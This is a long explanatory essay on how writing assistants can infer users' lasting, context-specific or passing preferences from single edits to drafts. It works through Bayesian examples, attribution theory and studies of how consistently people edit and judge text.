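# Single edits as ambiguous evidence of a user's lasting preferences

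## What does a learner see when a user edits a draft, and what must it infer?

Many writing assistants use a large language model to produce a first draft, which the user corrects before sending or filing it. A system that learns from user edits compares its draft with the version the user kept and tries to infer how that person wants text written, so that later drafts need less correction. Researchers call a preference the user has not stated a *latent preference*. Inferring it is hard because quite different preferences can lead to the same correction.

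Suppose a purchasing manager asks an assistant to write to a supplier. The assistant drafts: "Dear Martin, I hope this email finds you well. Could you confirm that order 4417 will arrive on 12 March?" The manager deletes "I hope this email finds you well" and sends the rest. The next day the manager asks for another email, which may or may not be to Martin, and the assistant has to decide whether to open with a pleasantry.

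### The learning protocol

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes this setting as a series of rounds. In each round the assistant receives a context x, which contains the user's request and whatever else the system can read, such as the screen, the time or the user's calendar. It writes a draft y, which the user turns into a final text y′. The assistant then incurs a cost c = Δ(y, y′), where Δ is the edit distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn y into y′. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The learner tries to minimize the total cost over all rounds. Every ordinary use of the assistant adds one more record to learn from, so there is no separate training phase.

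If each word and the full stop count as one token, deleting the pleasantry has an edit cost of 8. If the manager had sent the draft unchanged, y′ would equal y and the cost would be zero. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, call that case an *empty edit* and treat it like any other edit.

Gao and colleagues add preferences in a second version of the protocol, which they call PRELUDE. Before drafting, the assistant uses the past rounds and the present context to form a plain-language description f of what the user wants, such as "no opening pleasantries", and it drafts accordingly. The user then edits according to their true latent preference, f⋆. Gao and colleagues assume that f⋆ drives all the user's edits in that round, and that an assistant with f = f⋆ would reduce the edits to the minimum possible. Their algorithm for this setting,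 CIPHER, uses a language model to write the description that best explains each substantial edit.

The learner sees x, y and y′ and can compute c, but it never sees f⋆. Misra and colleagues point out that the same record can be used for three kinds of training: y′ can serve as an answer to imitate, the pair as evidence that the user prefers y′ to y, and the edit distance as a penalty. None of the three requires knowing why the user made the change.

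Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a real user's preference may have several parts and may depend on context, as when someone writes informally to family and formally to a colleague. It may also change with time or rest on information that the context does not contain. Users may not know all their preferences, or may leave them out of the request. Gao and colleagues add in a footnote that users may still make some edits even when the assistant has the right preference, because the model may apply it badly or users may edit in ways inconsistent with what they prefer.

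The protocol accommodates some of this by letting f⋆ differ from round to round. But if f⋆ could take any value in any round, the manager's deletion would carry no information about tomorrow's email, so something has to stay fixed for learning to be possible. In their experiments, Gao and colleagues simulated the user with the language model GPT-4 and gave it preferences that depended only on the type of source document and stayed the same for all 200 rounds. The experiments therefore tested preferences that depend on context, but not preferences that drift.

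Text that the user leaves alone is also hard to interpret. An untouched pleasantry, for example, is weak evidence that the manager likes pleasantries. Misra and colleagues simulated a "weak user" who acts on only some of their preferences in any one edit. In a summarization task, training a model to imitate the edited texts cut the average edit distance (as a fraction of the draft's length) from 0.95 to 0.54 when the simulated user had fixed everything, but only to 0.93 when the user had fixed a random part. People may also keep wording because it was already there. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes participants who reworked AI suggestions into their own voice but often kept their central framing.

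### Repairs and personal changes

Suppose the purchase order gives the delivery date as 21 March, and the manager also changes "12" to "21" in the draft. That change is a *repair*, an edit that any competent reader who knew the facts would make. Deleting the pleasantry is a *personal change*, because the sentence was grammatical and ordinary in business email, and another manager would have sent it.

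Gao and colleagues acknowledge that users edit for correctness as well as taste, but they formally assume that every edit comes from the user's latent preference. A learner that applied this assumption literally would try to infer a preference from the corrected date. Edit distance does not distinguish the two kinds of edit. Correcting the date has an edit distance of 1 and deleting the pleasantry has an edit distance of 8, although the wrong date was the more serious fault.

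Research on post-editing, in which people correct machine translations, gives some idea of how common unnecessary edits are. Koponen and Salmi (2017), in *Post-editing quality*, count an edit as necessary if the sentence would otherwise be incomprehensible, ungrammatical or inaccurate. Five translation students corrected a Finnish machine translation of a 385-word English text and were told to keep as much of the machine's output as possible. Even so, 34% of their edits were unnecessary. Koponen and Salmi cite an earlier study by de Almeida that put such "preferential" changes at 16% to 25%, depending on the language pair.

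Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared how specialists in language technology and a group of translators and linguists edited 24 machine-translated abstracts. The specialists replaced one correct rendering with another in 20.4% of their annotated cases, and the translators and linguists did so in 11.3% of theirs. The annotated cases include errors that the editors overlooked. Of the passages they did change, about 32% and 25% respectively had been correct to begin with, including those the edits made worse. The samples are small, and the figures do not transfer directly to email, because translators can check correctness against a source text and most of an email's wording has no comparable reference.

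The mix of edits also varies with the kind of text. *Confident but Wrong* (2026), a study of Sinhala translations, found that 49.5% of sampled edits to literary texts were purely stylistic, while punctuation and spelling fixes dominated in news.

An assistant can try to filter out repairs before it learns anything. In *DoubleAgents*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built an email assistant for people who organise seminars. They prompted its language model to ignore edits to content, such as specific dates, and to record only edits to format and style. This would correctly discard the change from 12 to 21 March. But the distinction between content and style doesn't quite match the one between repairs and personal changes. A manager who adds the order number to every subject line has a preference about content, and one who fixes a misspelt greeting is making a repair. An edit to a date can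 also reflect a preference, such as changing "12/03" to "12 March". In Long and colleagues' walkthrough, the assistant picks up the user's date format and applies it to the next email.

### Four explanations of a personal change

The manager may have deleted the pleasantry simply because they dislike such openings. A *lasting preference* holds across the user's tasks and over time, so if the deletion reflects one, the assistant should leave the pleasantry out of the next email, whoever receives it. A lasting preference is the most useful thing an edit could reveal, but it is easy to assume one too quickly. *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that remember their users, uses explicit rules to select clear and stable preferences. The rules exclude passing moods, one-off requests, and wishes about how to rewrite or polish one particular text.

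Perhaps the manager is brisk with suppliers and warm with clients. A *context-specific preference* recurs, but only for certain recipients, document types or purposes. Gao and colleagues gave their simulated user a preference for informal emails to friends with no closing, and for a professional greeting and closing in reports to superiors. If the manager's preference is context-specific, the assistant should omit the pleasantry when it next writes to Martin and keep it when it writes to a client. But the assistant cannot tell from one deletion the preference's *scope*, meaning the set of future tasks to which it applies. The manager may want the pleasantry omitted only for Martin, for all suppliers, or in all short requests for information. Long and colleagues have their assistant record the circumstances along with the edit (a changed sign-off, say, in a first email to a particular speaker),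 and they warn the model in the drafting prompt to consider whether an old edit suits a new recipient.

The narrowest context is a single occasion. If Martin's warehouse flooded last week, "I hope this email finds you well" reads badly, and the manager would have deleted it whatever their usual habits. The learner should use the pleasantry again once the occasion has passed, even in emails to Martin. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) handles such cases by storing a scope with each remembered item. In the paper's example, an order for oat milk is marked as applying to one delivery only, so it does not affect later orders.

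A *change of mind* can mean two things, which call for nearly opposite responses. The first is a change within the task. Hayes and Flower (1980), in *Writing as Problem Solving*, observed that writing may itself modify the writer's goals, and reading a draft plausibly has the same effect. Long and colleagues similarly observe that people delegating to a system often do not know what they want until they see it act. The manager asked for a friendly note, saw it on the screen, remembered that the last two deliveries had come late, and decided to be cooler. The draft had matched what the manager originally wanted. The assistant should therefore write the next email as it would have before the edit, because the new goal applied only to this message.

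The other change of mind happens between tasks. Suppose the manager has kept the assistant's pleasantries for a year but no longer wants them. The assistant should leave them out of the next email, as with any newly discovered lasting preference, but it must also stop relying on a year of contrary evidence. Lu and colleagues keep the old entry and mark it as superseded by a later preference, or as retracted if the user asked the system to stop using it. Knowing when to do this is hard. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) reconstruct users' preferences from long records of social-media activity, treating an isolated contradiction as noise and a repeated one as a possible shift. This rule protects a well-supported preference from one odd day, but a system that follows it will miss the first sign of every real change.

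Finally, the deletion may reflect no preference. *Noise* is variation in edits that comes from a slip, fatigue, or an arbitrary choice between equal wordings. The manager may have deleted the sentence by accident while selecting text, or removed it despite thinking the draft no better or worse without it. The assistant should then change nothing. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026), a study of a question-and-answer site for programmers, describes a class of rejected edits that reword a post without improving it, although an editor who swaps equivalent phrases may still be following a personal preference. In a simulation by Gao and colleagues, GPT-4 made changes when asked directly to edit a draft, even if the draft already satisfied the preference. The researchers therefore had it first check whether any edit was needed, a step that people editing their own email don't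 go through.

### Why developers use edits, and what edits leave out

Edits are appealing despite this ambiguity because they arise from ordinary use. The manager would have deleted the pleasantry whether or not a system was learning from the edit, so the feedback requires no extra work. Most people have little practice in writing instructions for a model, and Gao and colleagues suggest that users will often find it easier to fix a nearly acceptable draft than to rephrase the request. The usual way to collect feedback on a language model's output, by contrast, is to hire annotators to choose between or rank alternative responses, which is expensive and typically requires a quality check.

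Misra and colleagues add that users have a stake in the result, which gives some assurance of quality. That assurance is limited because the manager wants to get this email right and has no particular reason to make edits that are informative about the next one.

The learner does not see the reason for the change. Gao and colleagues describe edits as "inherently implicit" and open to diverse interpretations. In the supplier example, the request, the draft and the final text can be identical under all four explanations, so comparing the two versions more closely will not show which explanation is right. People sending email seldom explain their deletions, but some collections of revisions do include reasons. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026) surveys datasets that pair edits with the editors' comments, or scholarly revisions with the authors' replies to reviewers.

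Classifying the edit by its purpose, as much of the research in that survey does, wouldn't be enough either. The deletion would probably count as "simplification", a category that covers removing redundancy, but that label would fit both a manager who always dislikes pleasantries and one who was annoyed with Martin that morning.

Long and colleagues postpone the judgement. Their prompt tells the model to describe what the user changed and at what stage, with the instruction "Do not infer motives." That keeps the record accurate, but the assistant must still decide how to open the next email. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists separating transient from enduring preferences among the field's open questions. A "why?" box beside each edit would supply the missing reason, but filling it in would be extra work that learning from edits was supposed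 to spare the user.

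## Why can one edit not settle which explanation is right?

The user would have made the same deletion whether they had a lasting dislike of pleasantries, disliked them only in supplier emails, or had heard about Martin's flood. An observation favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation, and this deletion is about equally likely under all three.

### One deletion in numbers

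Bayes' rule shows how much the learner can infer from the edit. The learner gives each explanation a probability before the edit (the *prior*), multiplies it by the probability of the deletion if that explanation is true, and rescales the results to add up to one. This gives the *posterior* probabilities. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of deletion | Posterior |
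|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting preference | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.34 |
| Context-specific preference | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.48 |
| Passing wish | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| No preference | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

"Passing wish" covers both a need specific to this email and a goal that the manager revised while reading the draft, since neither applies to later emails. A taste that has changed since earlier tasks counts as lasting here, because later drafts should follow it. For the lasting preference, the product is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. The four products add up to 0.66, so the lasting preference's share is 0.225 / 0.66, or about 0.34.

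So the deletion is informative. The probability that it reflects no preference falls from 0.30 to 0.05. But the odds between a lasting and a context-specific preference were 5 to 7 before the edit and are still 5 to 7 after it, because the calculation multiplies both by 0.9. If the learner had started with 0.35 for lasting and 0.25 for context-specific, the same deletion would have put the lasting preference ahead, at 0.48 to 0.34. A system that concludes from this one edit that the manager dislikes pleasantries everywhere has taken the "everywhere" from its priors. (The example also assumes that the learner knows which feature of the text the manager meant to change, which is a separate difficulty.)

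### What a second email can separate

Suppose the manager next writes to a client, and the draft again opens with the pleasantry. The probability of a deletion is now 0.9 if the manager has a lasting preference and 0.1 under each of the other explanations. The probability of a lasting preference rises from 0.34 to 0.82 if the manager deletes the sentence again, and falls to 0.05 if the manager keeps it.

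Keeping the pleasantry for the client doesn't show that the manager has a context-specific preference. A manager who cut it because of the flood, or deleted it by accident, would also keep it for the client. To tell these cases apart, the assistant needs to see how the manager edits another email to a supplier on an ordinary day. The manager would be expected to delete the pleasantry again if the preference is context-specific, but not if the first deletion was a passing wish or an accident.

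| After the first deletion, the manager... | Lasting | Context-specific | Passing wish | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deletes it for a client | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| keeps it for a client | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| deletes it for a supplier again | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| keeps it for a supplier | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| keeps it for a client, then deletes it for a supplier | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

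If the manager repeats the edit in an email to a supplier, a passing wish or an accident becomes very unlikely, but the odds of a lasting preference against a context-specific one stay at 5 to 7. However many supplier emails the manager edits this way, the assistant will not learn from them what to write to a client.

The odds between a passing wish and no preference are 3 to 1 in every row. No email written next week can change them, because neither explanation implies anything about next week. Only evidence from the same occasion would help, such as another email to Martin that afternoon. This hardly matters for drafting, since the assistant should go back to its usual opening in both cases.

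These tests are awkward because the assistant has to repeat the pleasantry that the user has just removed. If it leaves the pleasantry out of the client email, a manager who would have deleted it will send the draft unchanged, and a manager who would have kept it may well do the same. The assistant therefore learns most when it includes the pleasantry.

The arithmetic also assumes that the emails are independent once the explanation is fixed. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) makes the same assumption when updating beliefs about a person from a series of choices. The assumption is convenient, but two emails that the manager edits in the same bad-tempered half hour provide less evidence than two edited independently.

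Further evidence can come from a different edit. If the manager also cuts "Thank you so much in advance" from a note to a client, that supports a general taste for brisk emails. Support from evidence other than the edit that suggested the preference is called *corroboration*. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) introduces a test of whether assistants that make bookings can find it. In one set of tasks, the value the assistant needs, such as economy class, appears only once in the user's history. Yoon and colleagues note that a single occurrence may be incidental, so the assistant has to look for the same preference in other choices, such as cheap restaurants and compact rental cars. But they built every history so that choices supporting the preference outnumber those against it, so the benchmark provides little evidence of whether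 a model would notice that a lone choice was incidental.

### Consistency, distinctiveness and consensus

In the 1960s, social psychologists studied a similar problem when they asked how people explain someone's behavior. Harold Kelley proposed in 1967 that people look for *covariation*, attributing an effect to whatever is present when the effect occurs and absent when it does not. *A Probabilistic Contrast Model of Causal Induction* (Cheng and Novick, 1990) describes the three kinds of information that Kelley's model uses. *Consistency* is whether the person responds the same way to the same thing on other occasions. *Distinctiveness* is whether the person responds differently to other things. *Consensus* is whether other people respond as this person did.

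The second supplier email in the example tests consistency, and the client email tests distinctiveness. Kelley predicted that people would attribute behavior to the person when consistency is high but distinctiveness and consensus are low, as when the manager always deletes pleasantries from every kind of email and other users leave them in. Low consistency with high distinctiveness and low consensus points to the circumstances, as with the flood. When all three are high, the cause lies in the thing the person is responding to.

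If most users delete the pleasantry from emails to suppliers, the drafts are probably at fault, an explanation the worked example left out. Recording the deletion as one manager's taste would still produce the right email for that manager, but every other user would have to keep deleting the sentence, and the assistant might wrongly infer that this manager is brisk in other ways too. Agreement among users can also show that an edit is a repair, such as the corrected delivery date, even if the assistant doesn't understand the content. It can't distinguish a fault from a very widespread taste, but the remedy for both is to change the default draft.

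*The How and What of Why* (McArthur, 1972) tested the model on 87 Yale undergraduates. Each read 16 short reports, such as "John laughs at the comedian", and chose whether the cause was the person, the stimulus (here the comedian), the circumstances or some combination. For 64 students, McArthur added statements indicating high or low consensus, distinctiveness and consistency. The other 23 saw only the event, which is roughly an assistant's position after one edit, and they disagreed widely. Of their answers, 24% named the person, 23% the person and stimulus together, 18% the stimulus and 10% the circumstances, with the rest naming other combinations. When the added statements indicated low consensus, low distinctiveness and high consistency, 86% of answers named the person.

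McArthur also examined a pattern that Kelley had not singled out, in which consistency and distinctiveness are high but consensus is low. A context-specific preference would produce this pattern. Attributions to the person and stimulus together rose from 23% to 35%. McArthur argued that this combination suggests a specific habit or attitude towards that one stimulus rather than a general disposition. A manager who is brisk only with suppliers fits this description.

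Consensus influenced the students least, accounting for about 6% of the variation in how often they blamed the person, against 22% for distinctiveness and 16% for consistency. Students who saw only the events also preferred personal causes when the stimulus seemed just as plausible. For four everyday events, including "Sue is afraid of the dog", they blamed the person 35 times and the stimulus 3 times. McArthur concluded that people are biased towards explaining events by something about the person. Cheng and Novick disagree, arguing that participants fill in whatever the experimenter leaves unsaid and that their inferences are sound given what they assumed. Their own experiment, which specified more of the missing information, supported this.

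Whether or not people neglect consensus information, an assistant that sees only one user's edits has none. Suppose it adds the same unwelcome sentence to every draft, and all users delete it every time, from every kind of email. In Kelley's scheme, no cause stands out, because the sentence is always there and so nothing covaries with the deletion. Yet 45% of McArthur's participants attributed the behavior to the person when they saw this pattern, and an assistant limited to one user's history would do the same. It could find the real cause by comparing users or by sometimes leaving the sentence out.

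Cheng and Novick also point out that consensus information, as experimenters usually supply it, covers only other people's responses to this one stimulus on this one occasion. If the assistant knows that other managers keep the pleasantry when they write to Martin, it still doesn't know whether they keep it when they write to clients. Cheng and Novick's own model measures a cause by subtracting the probability of the effect when the factor is absent from its probability when the factor is present. If the manager deleted the pleasantry from nine of ten supplier emails and one of ten client emails, the contrast for "supplier" would be 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. After a single edit, the assistant has one supplier email and no client emails, so it cannot calculate the contrast.

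*The processes of causal attribution* (Kelley, 1973) offers a weaker tool, configuration, for judging from a single observation. One part of it is discounting, in which an observer trusts a proposed cause less when another plausible cause is also present. Bayes' rule gives the same result here. Suppose the assistant has read about the flood in an earlier message and so gives a passing wish a prior of 0.40, shrinking the other priors in proportion. After the deletion, the probability of a lasting preference is then 0.20 instead of 0.34. This correction is useful and requires nothing from the user, but the odds of a lasting preference against a context-specific one are still 5 to 7.

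### When one edit is enough

Animals sometimes learn from a single event. A rat that falls ill after eating a new food may avoid that food from then on. Cheng and Novick (1992) argue that this fits a covariation account, because the rat already knows from experience that it is seldom ill when it has not eaten the food. One event is enough when earlier experience shows what happens without the suspected cause.

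The user can supply more evidence directly by commenting on the edit. If the manager deletes the pleasantry and adds "never open with this", that comment is far more probable under a lasting preference than under the alternatives. If it is a hundred times more probable, the probability of a lasting preference rises from 0.34 to 0.98. The rise depends on this ratio, so it makes no difference that managers rarely leave such comments. A vaguer comment, such as "too chatty", helps less. It gives a reason for the deletion, which makes an accident very unlikely, but a manager who was thinking only of Martin could also have written it.

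The other source is experience with other users. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, explain how this can work with an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. You empty several bags of marbles and find that each contains only one colour, some all black and others all white. You then draw one black marble from a new bag. From that marble alone you could infer little about the rest of the bag, but after seeing the earlier bags you can reasonably expect all of it to be black. The belief that each bag is uniform in colour is an *overhypothesis*, general knowledge that guides which specific conclusions a learner considers.

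How far people generalise from one example depends on how much they expect a trait to vary. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and others, participants imagined meeting one brown-skinned, obese member of an unfamiliar island tribe. They concluded that most of the tribe had brown skin but estimated that far fewer were obese, often explaining that body weight, unlike skin colour, varies within a tribe.

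One deletion can be nearly conclusive or nearly worthless as evidence of what a user will do next, depending on how consistent each earlier user was. The model of Kemp and colleagues shows this if we treat each user as a bag and each decision to delete or keep a pleasantry as a marble. It estimates two quantities from earlier users. β is the overall share of deletions, and α is small if each user nearly always deletes or nearly always keeps, and large if every user does a bit of both. After a new user makes one deletion, the probability that the same user deletes the next pleasantry is (αβ + 1) / (α + 1). With α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, that deletion raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.95. With α = 10 and β = 0.25, it raises the probability only from 0.25 to 0.32.

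A developer could estimate α from past edits, but only if the log includes more than one email from the same user. Kemp and colleagues simulated drawing 64 marbles from different numbers of uniform bags. The model learned nothing about uniformity from one marble from each of 64 bags, and learned most from two marbles from each of 32 bags. Similarly, with one email from each of a thousand users, a developer could estimate how often people delete pleasantries, but not whether the same person tends to do it again. Even with two emails per user, if all of them went to suppliers, the developer could learn whether deletions repeat in that context, but not whether they carry over to clients.

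Kemp and colleagues extended the model so that it sorts categories into kinds, each with its own α. Such a learner could infer that users keep one date format everywhere but vary their greetings, and so give more weight to one edit to a date than to one edit to a greeting. They were modelling how children learn words, so it is an open question whether edits fall into such clear kinds.

There is better evidence that other people's choices are useful before a new user has done anything. Arcanjo and colleagues used seven survey and travel datasets in which people chose between trains, cars, beers or credit cards. A prior fitted to other people's choices predicted a new person's choices more accurately than an uninformed prior, by 11 to almost 50 percentage points. It remained more accurate than the alternatives as the person's own choices came in, but its advantage shrank.

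Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, studied preferences about how an AI system explains its answers. On their scale, 0 is a response written with no knowledge of the user and 100 is one written with the user's full list of preferences. Responses written for the average user scored 72 to 82 across four kinds of task. Asking five well-chosen questions, and using correlations learned from other users to fill in the rest, raised scores to between 77 and 87. Most of the benefit came from knowing what people usually want. But these were simulated users responding to direct questions, whose answers are much clearer evidence than an edit. Bose and colleagues say they did not test noisy, inconsistent or evolving preferences.

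### Users with unusual habits

High average scores can hide poor results for unusual users, and Bose and colleagues warn that responses aimed at the population mean fail these users. How badly a population prior fails them depends on what the prior contains. Kemp and colleagues observe that when someone draws a green marble from a new bag, a learner who believes "each bag is uniform" will expect more green, while one who believes "each bag is all black or all white" will not know what to expect. Similarly, an assistant that has learned only that users are consistent can cope with a manager who wants every email to open with a line of Latin. It will misjudge a manager with ordinary tastes but an unusual pattern, such as one who varies a habit that most people keep fixed.

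The supplier example shows the size of the error. Suppose the assistant has learned from past users that people who dislike pleasantries nearly always dislike them everywhere, so its priors are 0.60 for a lasting preference, 0.05 for a context-specific one, 0.05 for a passing wish and 0.30 for no preference. One deletion now raises the probability of a lasting preference to 0.82, which took two deletions under the original priors, so most users are spared a second deletion.

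Suppose the manager is brisk with suppliers and warm with clients. The manager deletes the pleasantry for a supplier, keeps it for a client and deletes it for another supplier. Under the original priors, the context-specific preference would then have a probability of 0.89. Under the population priors, it would have a probability of 0.40, still behind the lasting preference at 0.53. With those priors, the correct explanation takes the lead, at 0.75 to 0.11, only after the manager keeps the pleasantry for a second client.

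An overconfident prior would make this worse, and overconfident priors are easy to produce. When Arcanjo and colleagues had a language model guess people's preferences in place of survey data, the ranges it gave were too narrow. On the dataset where they tested this, they had to widen the ranges about sixteenfold before the system could learn properly from real choices. In another of their datasets, priors fitted to fewer than about six people were also badly overconfident. A developer whose small sample included nobody with a context-specific preference might even set the prior probability of such a preference to zero. No number of emails could then raise it, because Bayes' rule updates a prior by multiplying it.

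Even the slow recovery in the example depends on the assistant continuing to include the pleasantry in its drafts. If the assistant acts on the 0.82 and drops the pleasantry after the first edit, the manager can correct the mistake only by typing the sentence back in.

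## How consistent are people when they edit and judge text?

The supplier example assumed that a manager who dislikes pleasantries deletes them nine times in ten, and that one with no preference deletes them once in ten. Real people may be less consistent. To test this directly, researchers could give people the same draft twice, far enough apart for them to forget their first edits, and compare the results. No published study seems to have done this. The closest evidence comes from people who judged the same texts twice, and from experiments in which people edited a series of different drafts.

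### Judging the same texts twice

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to a question they had previously asked ChatGPT. A language model had written one answer using personal details about the participant and the other without them. Participants rated which answer they would rather receive on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

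| First judgement | Same answer preferred three days later | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Moving to "about the same" on the second occasion counted as a change, so the 24 changes were not all reversals.

We can roughly convert the 68% into an error rate by assuming that each person has a fixed preference for one answer and that each choice matches it with probability q. Two choices agree if both match the preference or both miss it, so the probability of agreement is q² + (1 − q)². Setting this equal to 0.68 gives q = 0.8, which means about one choice in five would go against the person's own preference. If the manager's edits were that noisy, the rates would be 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.9 and 0.1. Deleting the pleasantry for a supplier and then for a client would then raise the probability of a lasting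 preference to 0.66, compared with 0.82 under the original rates.

Choosing between responses is a different task from editing, though, and edits could be more or less reliable. A participant comparing two long answers has to weigh content, length and tone at once, whereas the manager acted on one sentence and took the trouble to remove it. But the researchers had picked pairs that differed substantially, and people would probably be less consistent about two nearly equal wordings. The sample is also so small that, even if strength of preference made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 58.6% and 73.9% would appear by chance about one time in six.

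People may be steadier when they describe texts than when they say which they prefer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some of the same pairs with the order reversed. They gave the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases and never moved by more than one point. In the preference judgments, people who first called an answer "much better" later changed sides or became indifferent in 12 of 46 cases, a move of at least two points. The comparison is only suggestive, because different people judged different texts.

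People also differ widely in how consistent they are. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *DRACULA*, had computer scientists choose from proposed changes to a research report, such as "Add a section on datasets". When 18 of them chose again later, their selections matched the earlier ones with an F1 score of 0.672, where 1 means identical selections. Individual scores ranged from 0.434 to 0.945. A learner could rely heavily on one choice by the most consistent person in that group and hardly at all on one by the least consistent, but it would need repeated observations to tell them apart.

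### The missing study of repeated edits

Professional translation is a good place to look for people editing the same text twice, because agencies keep detailed records of corrections. In *A Bayesian approach to translators' reliability assessment*, Miccheli, Leban and colleagues (2022) ask how often a translator who had forgotten the first attempt would produce the same translation again. Their data cover more than 74,000 jobs from one translation company, but each job has only one review. They therefore estimate each reviewer's consistency from how that person's scores vary across different jobs, after allowing for other factors such as the translator's skill. By this measure, the most expert translators are also the most consistent. *Temporal Dynamics of Emotion and Cognition in Human Translation* (2024) compares several sessions by the same translators, but it compares their typing rhythm,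 and the texts differ.

Translators often make the same correction many times within one document. In *APEX-VW*, Escribe, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2026) collected data from translations of British health service documents. One text mentions a "virtual ward" 35 times. The machine kept translating this as *sala virtual*, and the translators had to replace it throughout with their preferred term, *unidad de hospitalización virtual*.

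This regularity is weak evidence of how steady a translator's own taste is. The translators had a list of approved terms and software that checked for consistency, and a third linguist proofread the results to make the terminology uniform. Similarly, edits made under an office style guide could be very consistent but reflect only what the employer wants, and the user might write quite differently in a private email.

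### Simulated editors and real ones

Even without repeated edits of the same draft, researchers can test whether people's edits are regular enough for a system to learn from. Gröner and Chiou (2026) tested this with simulated editors and then with people in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, using a simplified version of Gao and colleagues' protocol.

In the simulation, the language model GPT-4o summarised 20 short Wikipedia articles. It also played the editors, who each had to make the summaries suit a particular audience, such as busy managers or young children watching television. As in Gao and colleagues' simulation, the editor first checked whether a summary needed any change. Each editor had the same audience for all 20 articles, so its preferences never changed.

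Gröner and Chiou compared three ways of producing the summaries. The baseline did not learn from the edits. *In-context learning* showed the model the last five drafts with their edited versions. *Rolling preferences* had the model keep a list of what the user seemed to want and update it after each edit. The main outcome was the BERTScore between the draft and the edited version, which measures how close the two texts are in meaning.

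Both learning methods beat the baseline after one edit but did not improve significantly between the second summary and the last. One example was enough because every edit reflected the simulated editor's whole preference. For managers, however, the baseline did about as well as the learning methods, which suggests that GPT-4o's ordinary summaries were already close to GPT-4o's standard for a manager's summary.

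For their second experiment, which used ten of the articles, Gröner and Chiou recruited 76 human participants, of whom 64 finished. They excluded 18 for taking less than five minutes and another 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged. The remaining 30 were spread over three methods and two audiences.

| Method | People | Drafts closer to the edited text by the end? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9 | No significant change (p = .291) |
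| In-context learning | 13 | No significant change (p = .311) |
| Rolling preferences | 8 | Yes (p = .003) |

Gröner and Chiou distrust the one success and conclude that neither method helped. All eight people in the rolling-preferences group seemed to have mostly cut sentences and rephrased little or nothing. Summaries took longer to load with that method, which may have tired participants or driven away the more careful ones. If participants make fewer changes as they tire, the final text stays closer to the draft, and the measure rises just as it would if the drafts had improved. Participants in the baseline group did not edit less towards the end, so half an hour of editing alone was not tiring enough to cause this.

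I would put less weight on the failure of in-context learning than that conclusion suggests.

With only 13 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement. The learning methods were also simple. Participants edited for an assigned audience and were told not to take too long, so we learn little about how consistently they would follow their own tastes. The study excluded people who left the first summary unchanged, although some may have been satisfied with it. Gröner and Chiou report that looser exclusion rules did not significantly affect their conclusions.

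The experiment also tested whether large edits mean strong dissatisfaction. Before editing, participants rated each summary's suitability from 0 to 100. The ratings fell as edit distance rose, but the correlation was only −0.32, so edit size accounted for about a tenth of the variation in a person's ratings. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* said whether a preference was slight or strong, but a learner that sees only an edit has no such label, and the edit's size is a poor substitute.

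Simulated and human editors also produced different texts. Summaries edited for children averaged 87.6 tokens when people edited them and 157.3 when GPT-4o did. Gröner and Chiou describe GPT-4o's styles as more extreme and more consistent than people's. Results from simulated users, including those of Gao and colleagues, therefore probably overstate how quickly a system can learn from a person.

### Do edits move a text towards the writer's own style?

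Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, studied 81 people trying to express their own style in texts such as wedding vows and apology letters. Each participant wrote two texts unaided, and for other tasks edited a language model's draft until it sounded like them. The researchers compared the texts using a model that represents writing style numerically.

They first checked that this model could recognise individual writers. Given one of a participant's unaided texts, it picked out the same person's other text from 81 candidates 45% of the time, against about 1% by chance. The two texts were for different tasks, so at least some habits carried over between kinds of writing. However, the researchers had told participants that a $3 bonus depended on keeping a consistent style (they paid everyone anyway), which may have made people more consistent than usual.

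Editing moved the drafts about half a standard deviation towards each participant's own style. It moved them further towards that participant's unaided texts than towards other people's, so participants were doing more than making the drafts sound generally human. But the edited texts were still closer in style to the model's writing than to the participants' own, so the draft had influenced what they kept.

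Participants differed considerably in what they changed. Some cut flowery language, while others added stock phrases such as "She will forever be a part of our lives." Some reworked the draft's sentences, while others mostly left them alone and added new passages. Together, participants removed 23% of the 254 em dashes in the drafts. A few people may have removed every dash, or many people may have removed some, and only the first pattern would let a learner predict what a particular person will do next.

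Some apparent slips turned out to be habits. One participant added two lines containing a misspelt word and two commas with no space after them. A filter for careless errors would probably discard all three, but this participant had also left out the space after all six commas in their unaided writing. Missing spaces were rare among the other participants, so they helped to identify this writer. However, the habit doesn't show that the writer would want an assistant to leave out the spaces in future drafts.

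### Edits that depend on new information

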